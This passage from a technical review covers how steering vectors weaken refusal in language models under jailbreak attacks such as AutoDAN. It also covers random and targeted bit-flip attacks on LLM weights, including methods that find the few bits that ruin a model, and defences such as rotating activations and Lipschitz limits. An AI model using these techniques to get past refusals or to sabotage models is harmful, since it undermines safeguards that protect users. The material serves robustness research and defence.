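Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, asked which steering vectors have this effect. For each of six models, they built nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. They measured the cosine between each vector and the refusal direction, and how quickly the attack success rate changed as they steered more strongly. Under an attack that dictates an agreeable opening to the reply, the correlation between these two measures was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. Steering raised attack success when the vector pointed against refusal and lowered it when the vector pointed along refusal. The sixth model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship under this attack, but showed one for plain requests (−0.82) and under an attack that forbids the usual phrases of refusal (−0.94).

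Nine vectors per model is a small sample, but the pattern recurs across models and attacks. Anyone can compute the cosine without running an attack. However, it measures only the vector's direction, not its length or how strongly later layers amplify it.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Under the dictated opening, the effect of one unit of cosine was about 1.5 times as large in Qwen 32B as in Qwen 7B. But for plain harmful requests, the effect was similar at all four Qwen sizes. The steering vectors may also be longer in some models than in others, which would change the effect per unit of cosine even if the models were equally sensitive.

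Removing the overlap did not remove most of the harm, although the correlations suggest that it should have. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, then trained an algorithm to find a better direction to remove, one that would restore refusals while preserving the intended effect of the steering. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven attack settings.

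| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The standard refusal direction therefore seems to be partly a marker for other directions that contribute to refusal. Vectors that oppose it probably oppose those directions too, which may weaken refusal more. The learned direction is closer to the cause, and removing it also helped against three attacks that the researchers had not used in training. But they found it by optimising refusal behaviour directly, so it explains a vulnerability but does not independently predict one.

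Llama-3.1-8B also doesn't fit the simple geometric account. If only the overlap mattered, reversing a steering vector should reverse its effect on safety. But under AutoDAN, an automated prompt attack, steering in either direction raised the success rate, by 14.3 points one way and 12.7 the other. Korznikov and colleagues' harmful features also had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Some failures may therefore come just from moving activations far from where they normally lie. A full predictor would have to include both a perturbation's direction and its size relative to the distance at which the model stops refusing.

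## Bit flips and other hardware faults in language models

Someone who can write to a model's activations chooses both the direction and the size of the perturbation. A bit flip allows far less choice, because it changes a single number and that number's storage format determines the size of the change.

Cosmic rays, ageing chips and low supply voltages flip bits at random. The risk from these accidents depends on how much damage a typical flip does and how often a disastrous one occurs. An attacker who disturbs the hardware on purpose tries to flip the few bits that do the most harm. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that 13 flips chosen by its method, progressive bit search, ruined the image classifier ResNet-18, while 100 random flips had little effect.

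The gap between random and targeted bit flips is much wider in language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in four models with 8-bit weights. For Llama-2-7B, this meant about 15.5 million flips per trial. Only one trial in 1,000 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 5 to above 100. With bits chosen by progressive bit search, 18 or fewer flips raised perplexity above 100 in each of eight models.

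### How far one flip moves a number

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the remaining digits. For ordinary values, it equals

± 2^(E − 15) × f

where E is the exponent field and f lies between 1 and 2. The number 0.01 is about 2⁻⁷ × 1.28, so E is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11000, which is 24. The number becomes 2⁹ × 1.28, or about 655, so the flip has multiplied it by 65,536. Flipping the sign bit would have changed it by only 0.02.

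An 8-bit integer weight is a whole number of quantisation steps between −128 and 127, with no exponent. Its top bit, the sign bit, contributes −128 when set, so flipping it moves the weight by exactly 128 steps, for example from 5 to −123. In a common scheme, the step is the largest weight in the matrix divided by 127, so the flip moves any weight in the matrix by about 1.01 times the largest one, a large but bounded change.

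To first order, a bit flip changes the loss by the weight's gradient times the distance the weight moves. This estimate works better for integer weights than for floating-point ones. Flipping the sign bit moves every integer weight in the matrix by the same distance, so the gradient alone ranks the weights by estimated damage. That distance is also short enough that the estimate may be accurate.

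The floating-point flip is far too large for a derivative to predict its effect well. Suppose the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, and a fault changes one of them from 0.01 to 655. The root mean square by which RMSNorm divides then rises from 1 to about 10.3. A linear estimate made before the fault would put the corrupted number at about 655 after normalisation, but the true value is about 64, the highest this step can produce from 4,096 numbers. All the other numbers shrink to a tenth of their size, which the linear estimate misses almost entirely. Rakin and colleagues searched for flips in integer weights, whose range is bounded, and not in floating-point exponents.

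### When random faults do harm

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, June 2026) reports the broadest test of random faults. The researchers used a fault-injection tool they call LLMFI to test Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks in reasoning, multilingual understanding, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit of a 16-bit number, either an activation or a stored weight, at a random place in the model. They ran ten trials for every question.

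Each fault occurred at one of three stages. During prefill, the model reads the prompt and caches keys and values, the vectors that later tokens attend to. It then produces the first token of the answer, and finally decodes the remaining tokens one at a time. The table gives average accuracy over the three models for four of the tasks, with activation faults first and weight faults second in each pair of figures.

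| Task | No fault | Fault during prefill | Fault at first token | Fault during decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3% | 75.7% / 74.9% | 73.4% / 75.8% | 76.2% / 76.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7% | 82.8% / 82.1% | 79.5% / 83.1% | 83.7% / 83.7% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 61.2% | 60.4% / 59.3% | 60.0% / 59.0% | 60.5% / 60.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 40.2% / 38.2% | 38.5% / 37.4% | 42.0% / 41.9% |

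Faults during prefill and at the first token did the most harm, partly because of the task formats. In a multiple-choice question the first token is the answer, so a later fault can't change the score. In the programming task, a fault at a random decoding step may occur after the model has written the useful part of the answer.

A more general reason why prefill matters is that the model uses the cache to compute every later token. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that errors confined to prefill did more damage in Llama-2-7B than errors confined to decoding, both in summarising text and in solving word problems. How long a fault lasts also matters, because a corrupted activation affects one pass through the model, while a corrupted weight affects every pass that follows. Weight faults lowered average accuracy more than activation faults did in all the mathematics and programming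 tasks that Huang and colleagues ran.

The losses look small because most flips are harmless. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an activation during prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%, but it stayed above 80% when they flipped any other bit. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. The measured loss for random flips was also 1.3 points, which suggests that this bit causes nearly all the damage.

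Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found a similar peak when they flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit value changed the output without any warning in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. The rate for the neighbouring sign bit was also far below the peak.

The number format strongly affects how well a model survives random faults. Huang and colleagues rank 8-bit integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 and bfloat16 have eight exponent bits, so flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸. Float32 probably does better than bfloat16 because it has twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit that one.

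Average accuracy may also be too coarse a measure of resilience. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that random faults do more harm on tasks that require more complex reasoning. They caution that accuracy can make language models seem resilient when they are not.

### Vulnerable components

Huang and colleagues tested where faults do the most harm by injecting an activation fault into each transformer block in turn as the model produced its first token, keeping the bit and the type of location the same. Phi's accuracy on ARC fell from 85.2% without a fault to between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and to between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. They conclude that blocks partly correct errors from earlier blocks, through their nonlinear functions and residual connections,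 and that an error in the last blocks has too few blocks after it to correct it.

The correction is partial, since even the early faults lowered accuracy by at least three points. The researchers measured accuracy, not the size of the error, so some early errors may have reached the output undiminished but been too small to overcome the margin.

The differences between parts of a block were larger. The feed-forward part of a block expands the vector (in Phi, from 3,072 numbers to 16,384) and then reduces it to its original length. In the last block, faults in the reducing step did the most harm, lowering accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points depending on the model, and faults in the expanding step did the least. Huang and colleagues infer that expansion dilutes an error by spreading it over many numbers, while reduction concentrates it.

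This explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the tool flips a bit in a step's output. A fault in the expanding step's output still passes through the reduction, while a fault in the reducing step's output occurs after it.

Xie and colleagues offer an explanation that fits better. In OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the two most sensitive components were the reducing step and the output projection of attention, and the output projection need not shorten the vector. Normalisation follows both components, so one very large error raises the divisor and shrinks every other number in the vector, as in the example with 655. An error elsewhere in the block usually affects only a few numbers. The two components also write directly to the residual stream, so their errors skip the rest of the block's computation.

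Chai and colleagues measured how often a visible error in a component's output changed the model's answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, this happened more than 18% of the time for the output head, which computes the logits. Almost no computation follows the output head, so there is little to mask an error there. Across the six models they tested, the rate was roughly 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward parts and generally below 2% for normalisation layers.

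These rankings help engineers decide what to protect. Huang and colleagues added error checks only to the steps that shorten the vector or keep its length, which make up about 31% of the work in matrix multiplications. The checks prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss. But the rankings come from injecting faults and counting failures, so they don't show that a Jacobian could have identified the vulnerable components in advance.

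Depth predicts vulnerability less reliably than component type does. Xie and colleagues found earlier blocks somewhat more vulnerable, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite. A difference in their experiments could explain this, because Xie and colleagues put errors into every part of a block while the model read the prompt, so an early error could corrupt the cached keys and values of all later blocks. Chai and colleagues found the most vulnerable layer at the very start of Llama-3.2-3B but at layer 18 in Qwen3-0.6B.

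Faults can affect accuracy very differently even in neighbouring layers. When Huang and colleagues corrupted Phi's cache directly, accuracy on ARC was 82.5% for faults in layer 8 and 73.3% for faults in layer 9. A growth rate that changes gradually with depth would not predict such a large difference.

### Five ways to choose a single bit

In November 2026, Wang, Larson and colleagues tested how well existing methods identify individual bits that do serious damage when flipped (*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*). Five methods each selected 64 bits for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The researchers flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit versions of the weights, measured accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions, and restored the original weights after each test.

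The methods use different information:

- DNL works from the weights and needs no data.
- 1-DNL also uses random inputs.
- GDF, from *Invisible Hands* (2025), multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations it receives.
- AttentionBreaker uses an evolutionary search.
- Progressive bit search ranks bits by gradient, checks the measured loss, and repeats this after every flip.

The table shows how many of each method's 64 bits lowered accuracy by at least 10% of its original value. The number in brackets is how many lowered it by at least half.

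| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| 1-DNL | 12 (0) | 0 (0) | 13 (12) |
| GDF | 5 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 (1) | 0 (0) | 63 (62) |
| Progressive bit search | 4 (0) | 5 (3) | 45 (44) |

Progressive bit search gave very different results on two models of the same size. On Llama-2-7B, 60 of the 64 bits it selected each lowered accuracy by less than 10% when flipped, while on Mistral-7B, 44 of the 64 each lowered it by at least half.

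The numbers in brackets make some differences between models look larger than they are. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1% accuracy, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so falling to the level of guessing would reduce its accuracy by only 47%. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so the same fall would reduce its accuracy by 61%. This explains why AttentionBreaker's bits seem to do only moderate harm to Llama-2-7B, although 61 of the 64 raised its perplexity to 1,000 or more. In three vision-language models built on Llama-2-7B and tested on open-ended questions, flipping the same 64 bits always reduced accuracy by at least half. For progressive bit search, though, the contrast between Llama and Mistral is real, since it also appears at the 10% threshold and in perplexity.

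The poor result of Rakin and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B does not show that gradients are useless for attacking that model. They designed the method for flips that accumulate, so it chooses each new bit for a model that earlier flips have already damaged. That bit may do little harm to an intact model. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the flips did accumulate, and 18 or fewer ruined the same Llama model, though its weights were stored slightly differently.

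DNL and 1-DNL are the fairest pair to compare because both searched the same parts of the first five blocks. Across the three models, DNL found one bit that removed at least 10% of the accuracy when flipped, and 1-DNL found 25. Knowing how the model responds to an input therefore helps, even if the input is random. AttentionBreaker found 127 such bits, more than any other method, but its evolutionary search compares candidates by the damage they do. Like Kent's susceptibility ratio, it is therefore not an independent predictor.

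*SBFA* (2025), which Wang and colleagues did not test, is a method built for single bit flips. It scores each weight by combining its gradient with a limit on how far the weight may move, which is close to the first-order formula. The paper reports that flipping one bit chosen this way can reduce a language model to nearly random guessing. This result supports using gradients to find a critical bit, but gives little evidence of how well they rank the other bits.

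### Activation outliers

A weight's effect on its layer's output depends on the activation that it multiplies. If a flip changes the weight by ΔW and the incoming activation is x, the output changes by

Δy = x · ΔW

This holds exactly for flips of any size, because the layer is linear. Only the later effects require an approximation.

Language models have activation outliers, which are a few channels (fixed positions in a layer's input vector) with much larger values than the rest. In one layer of OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found a channel that reached about 6, while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same bit flip in a weight therefore changes the layer's output at least 30 times as much when the weight multiplies that channel as when it multiplies an ordinary one.

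They noticed this channel when they traced rare collapses under random bit flips back to single bits. They then checked one such bit in each of three models. Flipping it raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,500 in OPT-125M, from 5 to 22,000 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6 to 430,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, the affected weight received its input from the most active or second most active of its layer's 768 to 4,096 channels.

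Bits that can ruin a model on their own are extremely rare. Randomly flipping 3 in every 10,000 bits ruined Qwen2.5-7B in 3.4% of trials. If one critical bit caused each failure, about 115 of the 52 billion bits in the tested weights are critical.

GDF's score also relies on large activations, yet GDF found only six damaging bits across Wang and colleagues' three models. One possible reason is that the other half of the score uses the weight's current size, which doesn't predict the damage from a sign-bit flip because the flip moves large and small weights by the same 128 steps. GDF also searched only one block per model, which may have contained few critical bits.

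### A defence that rotates activations

Liu and Chen's defence, first released in March 2026, spreads each outlier over many channels. It multiplies the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the layer computes the same output as before, apart from small differences from rounding the new weights to 8 bits. An outlier spread evenly over 4,096 channels contributes 1/64 of its original size to each, so the outlier of 9.4 behind Llama-2-7B's critical bit would add about 0.15 to each. The method mixes the most active channels most thoroughly, which takes less computation than mixing all channels fully.

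Progressive bit search needed 79 flips to raise the perplexity of the protected OPT-125M above 100, and 99 flips to do the same to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The other six models stayed below 100 after 100 flips. The search ran from scratch on each protected model, with access to its weights and gradients but not to the details of the defence. Random flips caused no failures in 1,000 trials on each of four models.

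An ablation provides good evidence that the outliers cause the vulnerability. Liu and Chen kept the rotation's structure and overhead the same but assigned channels to it at random instead of by how active they were. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 with the random assignment and 5.3 with the original. The original did better in all 12 comparisons across four models.

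On an NVIDIA H200 processor, the defence added 0.1% to 0.6% to storage, 5% to 14% to the time to read a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% to the time to generate each new token. QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to compress models, protected the five largest models equally well against up to 100 bit flips, but it slowed prompt reading more.

The defence covers only the weight matrices. Embeddings, normalisation parameters and the scale factors that turn integers back into weights remain exposed. Liu and Chen calculated that recreating the three known one-bit failures in protected models would take between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. But an attacker does not have to recreate an old failure, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that an attack requiring fewer flips may exist.

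### Whether sensitivity ranks models

Apart from rounding, the rotation doesn't change what the model computes, so it doesn't change the Jacobian from input to output, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent or the margins either. These measures therefore can't distinguish a model that collapses after a few bit flips from its protected version, which survives 100.

Measuring sensitivity to the weights does not by itself solve this problem. Rotating a layer's weights also rotates their gradient, without changing the gradient's length or singular values. A perturbation of a given length, spread freely over the layer's weights, could therefore do as much harm as before. But a bit flip changes one weight at a time, so its effect depends on the largest individual entries of the gradient, which the rotation reduces. A useful score for comparing models would have to combine these entries with how far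 each possible flip can move a weight.

How far a bit flip moves a weight depends on how the operator stores the model. If each failure comes from one critical bit, Liu and Chen's single failed trial for Llama-2-7B implies about three critical bits, yet Wang and colleagues found at least 61 in the same model. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Wang and colleagues used one quantisation step for a whole matrix, while Liu and Chen used a separate step for each output channel. A single very large weight therefore makes every flip in the matrix larger when the matrix shares one step, but only the flips in its own channel when each channel has its own.

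Rankings of models under random faults are also unstable. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families failed less often overall. But that failure rate includes crashes, often caused by corrupted memory addresses, which have nothing to do with how the network amplifies errors. When they measured only how often visible errors in a component changed the answer, the larger Llama model was about 15% more vulnerable than the smaller one.

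A model can also be resilient because many flips hit weights it isn't using. Huang and colleagues compared Phi with a mixture-of-experts version, which activates only 20% to 30% of its expert subnetworks on these tasks. Weight faults during prefill lowered accuracy on ARC by 0.7 points in the mixture-of-experts model and 1.4 points in the ordinary one. Activation faults, which always hit values in use, lowered it by similar amounts, 1.3 points in the mixture-of-experts model and 1.1 in the ordinary one.

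Sensitivity helps identify vulnerable weights within one model, especially when it accounts for activation outliers and the size of each flip, but it misses some. There is no comparable evidence that it can rank models by vulnerability. Gemma-2-2B seemed safe from single bit flips under four of the five selection methods, but the fifth, progressive bit search, found three bits that each reduced its accuracy by at least half when flipped.

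## What it costs to limit amplification by design or penalty

If high gain makes a network easy to attack, lowering the gain should make attacks fail more often. Developers can add a penalty for high gain to the loss, but the penalty acts only at the training inputs and guarantees nothing elsewhere. They can also restrict the weights of every layer so that the gain of the whole network never exceeds a chosen limit. This restriction can greatly reduce accuracy because it applies to every possible input, including inputs that never occur.

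### A penalty on the Jacobian

Suppose an attacker can change an input by a distance of at most ε. To first order, the loss can rise by at most ε times the length of its gradient. By the chain rule, that gradient is the Jacobian of the logits multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which is never longer than √2 for cross-entropy. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, use this to show that, approximately,

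loss under attack ≤ loss + ε/2 + ε‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. Training that minimises the right-hand side should therefore lower the loss under attack too. Wu and Li penalise the model's own Jacobian because the gradient of the loss can be small simply because the loss is small.

For an ordinary network, the bound is extremely loose. Wu and Li's unpenalised network had a squared norm of 1,280, so with ε = 0.5 the bound is above 640, while guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. They therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, which was at most 0.2 in the tests below. With a factor under 1, the penalised loss may fall below the loss under attack, even to first order, though it stayed above in the training run they plotted.

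They trained a five-layer network on MNIST and attacked it with PGD, using perturbations of length 0.5.

| Weight of the penalty | Squared Jacobian norm | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% |

The penalty raised accuracy by about four points here, but Wu and Li used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The unpenalised network fitted all 1,000 but misclassified a tenth of the test images. With so little data, a penalty that smooths the network also reduces overfitting. The MNIST network of Storm and colleagues reached 98.88% accuracy without a penalty, so this experiment does not show how the penalty would affect the accuracy of a well-trained network.

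The weaker penalty provided most of the benefit. Making it ten times as strong cut the squared norm by a further 70% but added only 0.9 points of accuracy under attack. Some of that cut may come from smaller logits, which lower amplification without moving the decision boundary. Cross-entropy limits this effect because shrinking the logits lowers confidence and raises the loss. Testing with an attack that does not use gradients would help rule out gradient masking.

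Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network for each output. That means 10 passes for MNIST but about 50,000 for a typical language model. A random projection replaces them with a single pass:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with one coordinate for each of the C outputs.
2. Multiply each output by its coordinate of v, add the results, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input. This gives Jᵀv.
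3. Square the gradient's length and multiply by C.
4. Add the result to the loss, and differentiate again to update the weights.

The estimate is correct on average because each squared coordinate of v averages 1/C and the products of different coordinates average zero. Suppose a network has two outputs whose gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 4. The squared length in step 3 then lies between 9 and 16 and averages 12.5. Doubling that average gives 25, which equals 3² + 4².

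If one singular value dominates a Jacobian with ten outputs, a single estimate is typically off by about 120% of the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar inputs reduces the error to about 12%. Step 4 still makes training slower, because it has to differentiate through a gradient.

### Penalties inside the network

The penalty need not cover a network's full depth. In the continuous-time networks of Kuehn and Wöhrer, an input evolves from time 0 to time 10 before a final linear layer classifies it. They add this term to the loss:

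γ × average of max(λ(T₁), δ)

Here λ(T₁) is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the input up to time T₁, γ sets the penalty's strength, and δ = 0.05 is a threshold below which the penalty stops lowering the exponent.

Penalising only the early part of the network, up to time 2 in one design and 6 in the other, had a clearer effect than penalising the full depth, where the final layer had compensated for the penalty. The ridge of high exponents faded near the centre of the two-moons data, and the strip where the network's confidence lay between 40% and 60% widened. The network still separated the two classes. The early penalty also takes less computation, because the work grows with the square of the stopping time T₁. Stopping at time 2 takes about one twenty-fifth as much work as continuing to time 10.

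Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this makes the network more robust, because confident mistakes near the boundary become rarer. But widening the strip of uncertainty does not move the boundary, so an attacker who only wants a different label may need the same perturbation as before. They report no attack success rates, and their data have only two dimensions.

Panahi and colleagues instead target hidden gain that the readout ignores. They take a trained two-moons network and continue training it with extra loss terms. One term penalises this gain, and another penalises changes to the original logits to keep the boundary in place. A further term was meant to make task-visible gain decrease with distance from the boundary, but it stayed at zero throughout and so had no effect.

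After extra epochs of training with the extra terms, 6 of 4,813 test points had a higher hidden gain than the nearest boundary point, compared with 924 after the same number of extra epochs of ordinary training. Accuracy was 96.96% with the extra terms and 96.94% without them.

The median ratio of margin to gain, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which Panahi and colleagues describe as improved robustness. But the true distance depends only on where the boundary lies, and their method is designed to keep the boundary in place. If it does, an attacker needs almost the same perturbation as before, and the larger estimate mostly reflects a lower gain far from the boundary, where the formula tends to overestimate the distance.

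### A limit on every layer

A developer who wants a guarantee can restrict the weights during training:

1. After every update, estimate the largest singular value of each weight matrix.
2. If it exceeds the limit, reduce it. Spectral normalisation shrinks the whole matrix, while spectral capping lowers only the singular values above the limit. With a limit of 1, singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5 become 1, 0.5 and 0.125 under normalisation, and 1, 1 and 0.5 under capping.
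3. Use nonlinear functions whose slope never exceeds 1, or rescale them until this is true.
4. Multiply the limits of all the layers to obtain a bound on the gain of the whole network.

If each layer's amplification is limited to 1, the whole network's amplification is also at most 1, at any depth. A single run of the model then gives both an answer and a distance the input can move without changing that answer. Brau and colleagues stress that this guarantees stability but not correctness, so a confidently wrong answer will also stay the same for nearby inputs.

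The product of layer gains is usually a loose bound on the whole network's gain because layers stretch different directions. The bound is exact for a chain of orthogonal matrices. They preserve the length of every vector, so the chain's gain and the product of the layer gains are both 1.

Transformers need further changes. Adding a block's output to the residual stream can double a perturbation even if the block's own gain is only 1, and 12 such additions could multiply it by 4,096. Standard attention has no finite limit at all. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, therefore replaced the sum x + block(x) with a weighted average,

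(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of its square root, which keeps attention's gain at or below 1 as long as its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. And they removed LayerNorm.

### Transformers with a guaranteed limit

At small scale, limiting amplification did little harm to performance. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and an amplification bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare text. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their best model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6.

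They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

| Limit on each layer | Bound on the whole model | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

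The model with a bound of 10 on amplification had little more than half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline required four times as many training tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large guarantees practically nothing, because even with a margin of 10, the guaranteed distance would be around 10⁻²⁶³. For comparison, rounding erased changes below about 10⁻¹⁰ in the Llama test by Islam and colleagues.

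The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is a worst case, not an estimate of how much the model amplifies real inputs. With a limit of 16 per layer, a feed-forward block has a gain of at most 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227, where 1.1289 corrects for the slope of its nonlinear function. Twelve of these blocks in a row, the number in the version of GPT-2 that the benchmark reproduces, would give a bound of only about 10²⁸. Most of the exponent must therefore come from attention, whose possible gain increases with the size of its inputs. The calculation assumes that every block enlarges its input as much as its weights allow, then uses those sizes to bound the next attention block, so the worst cases compound from layer to layer.

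Real inputs stayed far from these worst cases. Across 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160. Replacing one token with another changes the input by an amount of order 1 and can move an activation by hundreds at most, so the average gain along such a path is modest, although a short stretch of it could still be steep.

Even a bound of 10 is weaker than it sounds, because Newhouse and colleagues measure size by root mean square, which averages the output change over about 50,000 logits. If the whole change falls on the two leading logits, the margin between them can move by about 3,000 times the size of the perturbation. A margin of 3 is then safe only against perturbations of up to about 0.1% of the size of a token's vector, whereas an adversarial suffix replaces whole tokens.

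The robustness test used small image classifiers, not these transformers. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected networks that each labelled about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the more restricted network lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. It was also less confident on unaltered images. This supports the claim that lowering the gain can weaken attacks without reducing accuracy, but the networks also used different training algorithms, Muon for the restricted one and AdamW for the other. Accuracy of 45% is low for CIFAR-10, so better networks might lose more accuracy when restricted.

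### Sensitivity during pretraining

Limits on the gain from input to output provide little information about how small changes grow during training. Liu, Xie and colleagues studied this growth in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* in November 2026. They perturbed a language model's weights or the running averages stored by its optimiser, AdamW, then continued training the original and the perturbed copy on the same data. The main model had 77 million parameters.

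A perturbation of 10⁻⁵ to the weights at step 2,000 left the validation loss almost unchanged. But 200 steps later, the perturbed and unperturbed copies disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. The same perturbation at step 4,000 had far less effect. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to predictions with small margins, which can change with little effect on the average loss.

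Lowering the learning rate, damping the optimiser's running averages and capping the size of updates stabilised training during the most sensitive periods. Disagreement about the next token fell to 0.83%, and the share of generated texts that matched exactly rose from 0.8% to 88.3%. However, the validation loss rose by 0.11 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms), from 3.919 to 4.030, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 50 to 56. Each stabilised step also took 21% longer.

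The sensitivity score may not be necessary for this result. A schedule that chose the periods by gradient size reduced disagreement to 0.76% at nearly the same loss, though fewer texts matched exactly. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate also predicted the final difference in updates better than the score did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.64 respectively. Smaller steps keep two training runs closer together but also slow learning, so some loss of performance is unsurprising.

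The study is about reproducible training and does not test resistance to attack. Its perturbations grow over hundreds of further training updates, whereas a bit flip in a deployed model alters weights that are no longer being trained.

### Image classifiers with a guaranteed limit

Researchers usually judge Lipschitz-limited image classifiers by certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly, with a label that provably stays the same for any input within a given distance of the image. True robust accuracy can't be lower than this figure.

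Most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones soon stopped improving. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that they often failed to fit even the training images of CIFAR-100, a small data set with 100 classes, and did much worse on ImageNet. One reason was the computation needed to keep weight matrices orthogonal. The paper's own network, also called LipNeXt, updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the rotations are small, a few matrix multiplications approximate them well, and a correction at the end of each epoch removes the accumulated error.

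LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel preserves the length of every input only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels doesn't qualify because it shrinks fine patterns. LipNeXt can still combine neighbouring pixels because it shifts some channels in different directions and then mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

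With these changes, the researchers could train models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which kept improving with size. They report higher accuracy and higher certified robust accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-limited networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet, certified robust accuracy rose by up to 8% for perturbations of length 1. Such a perturbation is still small, since spreading it evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels changes each value by less than 1/255.

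The main alternative to limiting amplification is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predicted labels. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists both approaches as the current best for certified robustness to perturbations measured by Euclidean length. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it must run the classifier many times per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

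Lipschitz limits have more mixed results against actual attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tested classifiers that choose the class of the nearest learned prototype. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 2.93 with a Lipschitz limit and 1.57 without one. On CIFAR-10, it needed 0.194 in both cases. Networks with the limit did better against weak gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet, but their advantage shrank as the attacks grew stronger, and in some tests the prototype classifier without the limit did better. Some of those tests used a one-step gradient attack, which may fail against a network with misleading gradients, so the reversal could be partly due to the weak attack.

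### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

Dividing all the logits by a large enough constant gives a network a low gain without reducing its accuracy. Low gain may conflict with accuracy when the network must also keep a margin large enough for its answers to stay the same within a given distance of an input.

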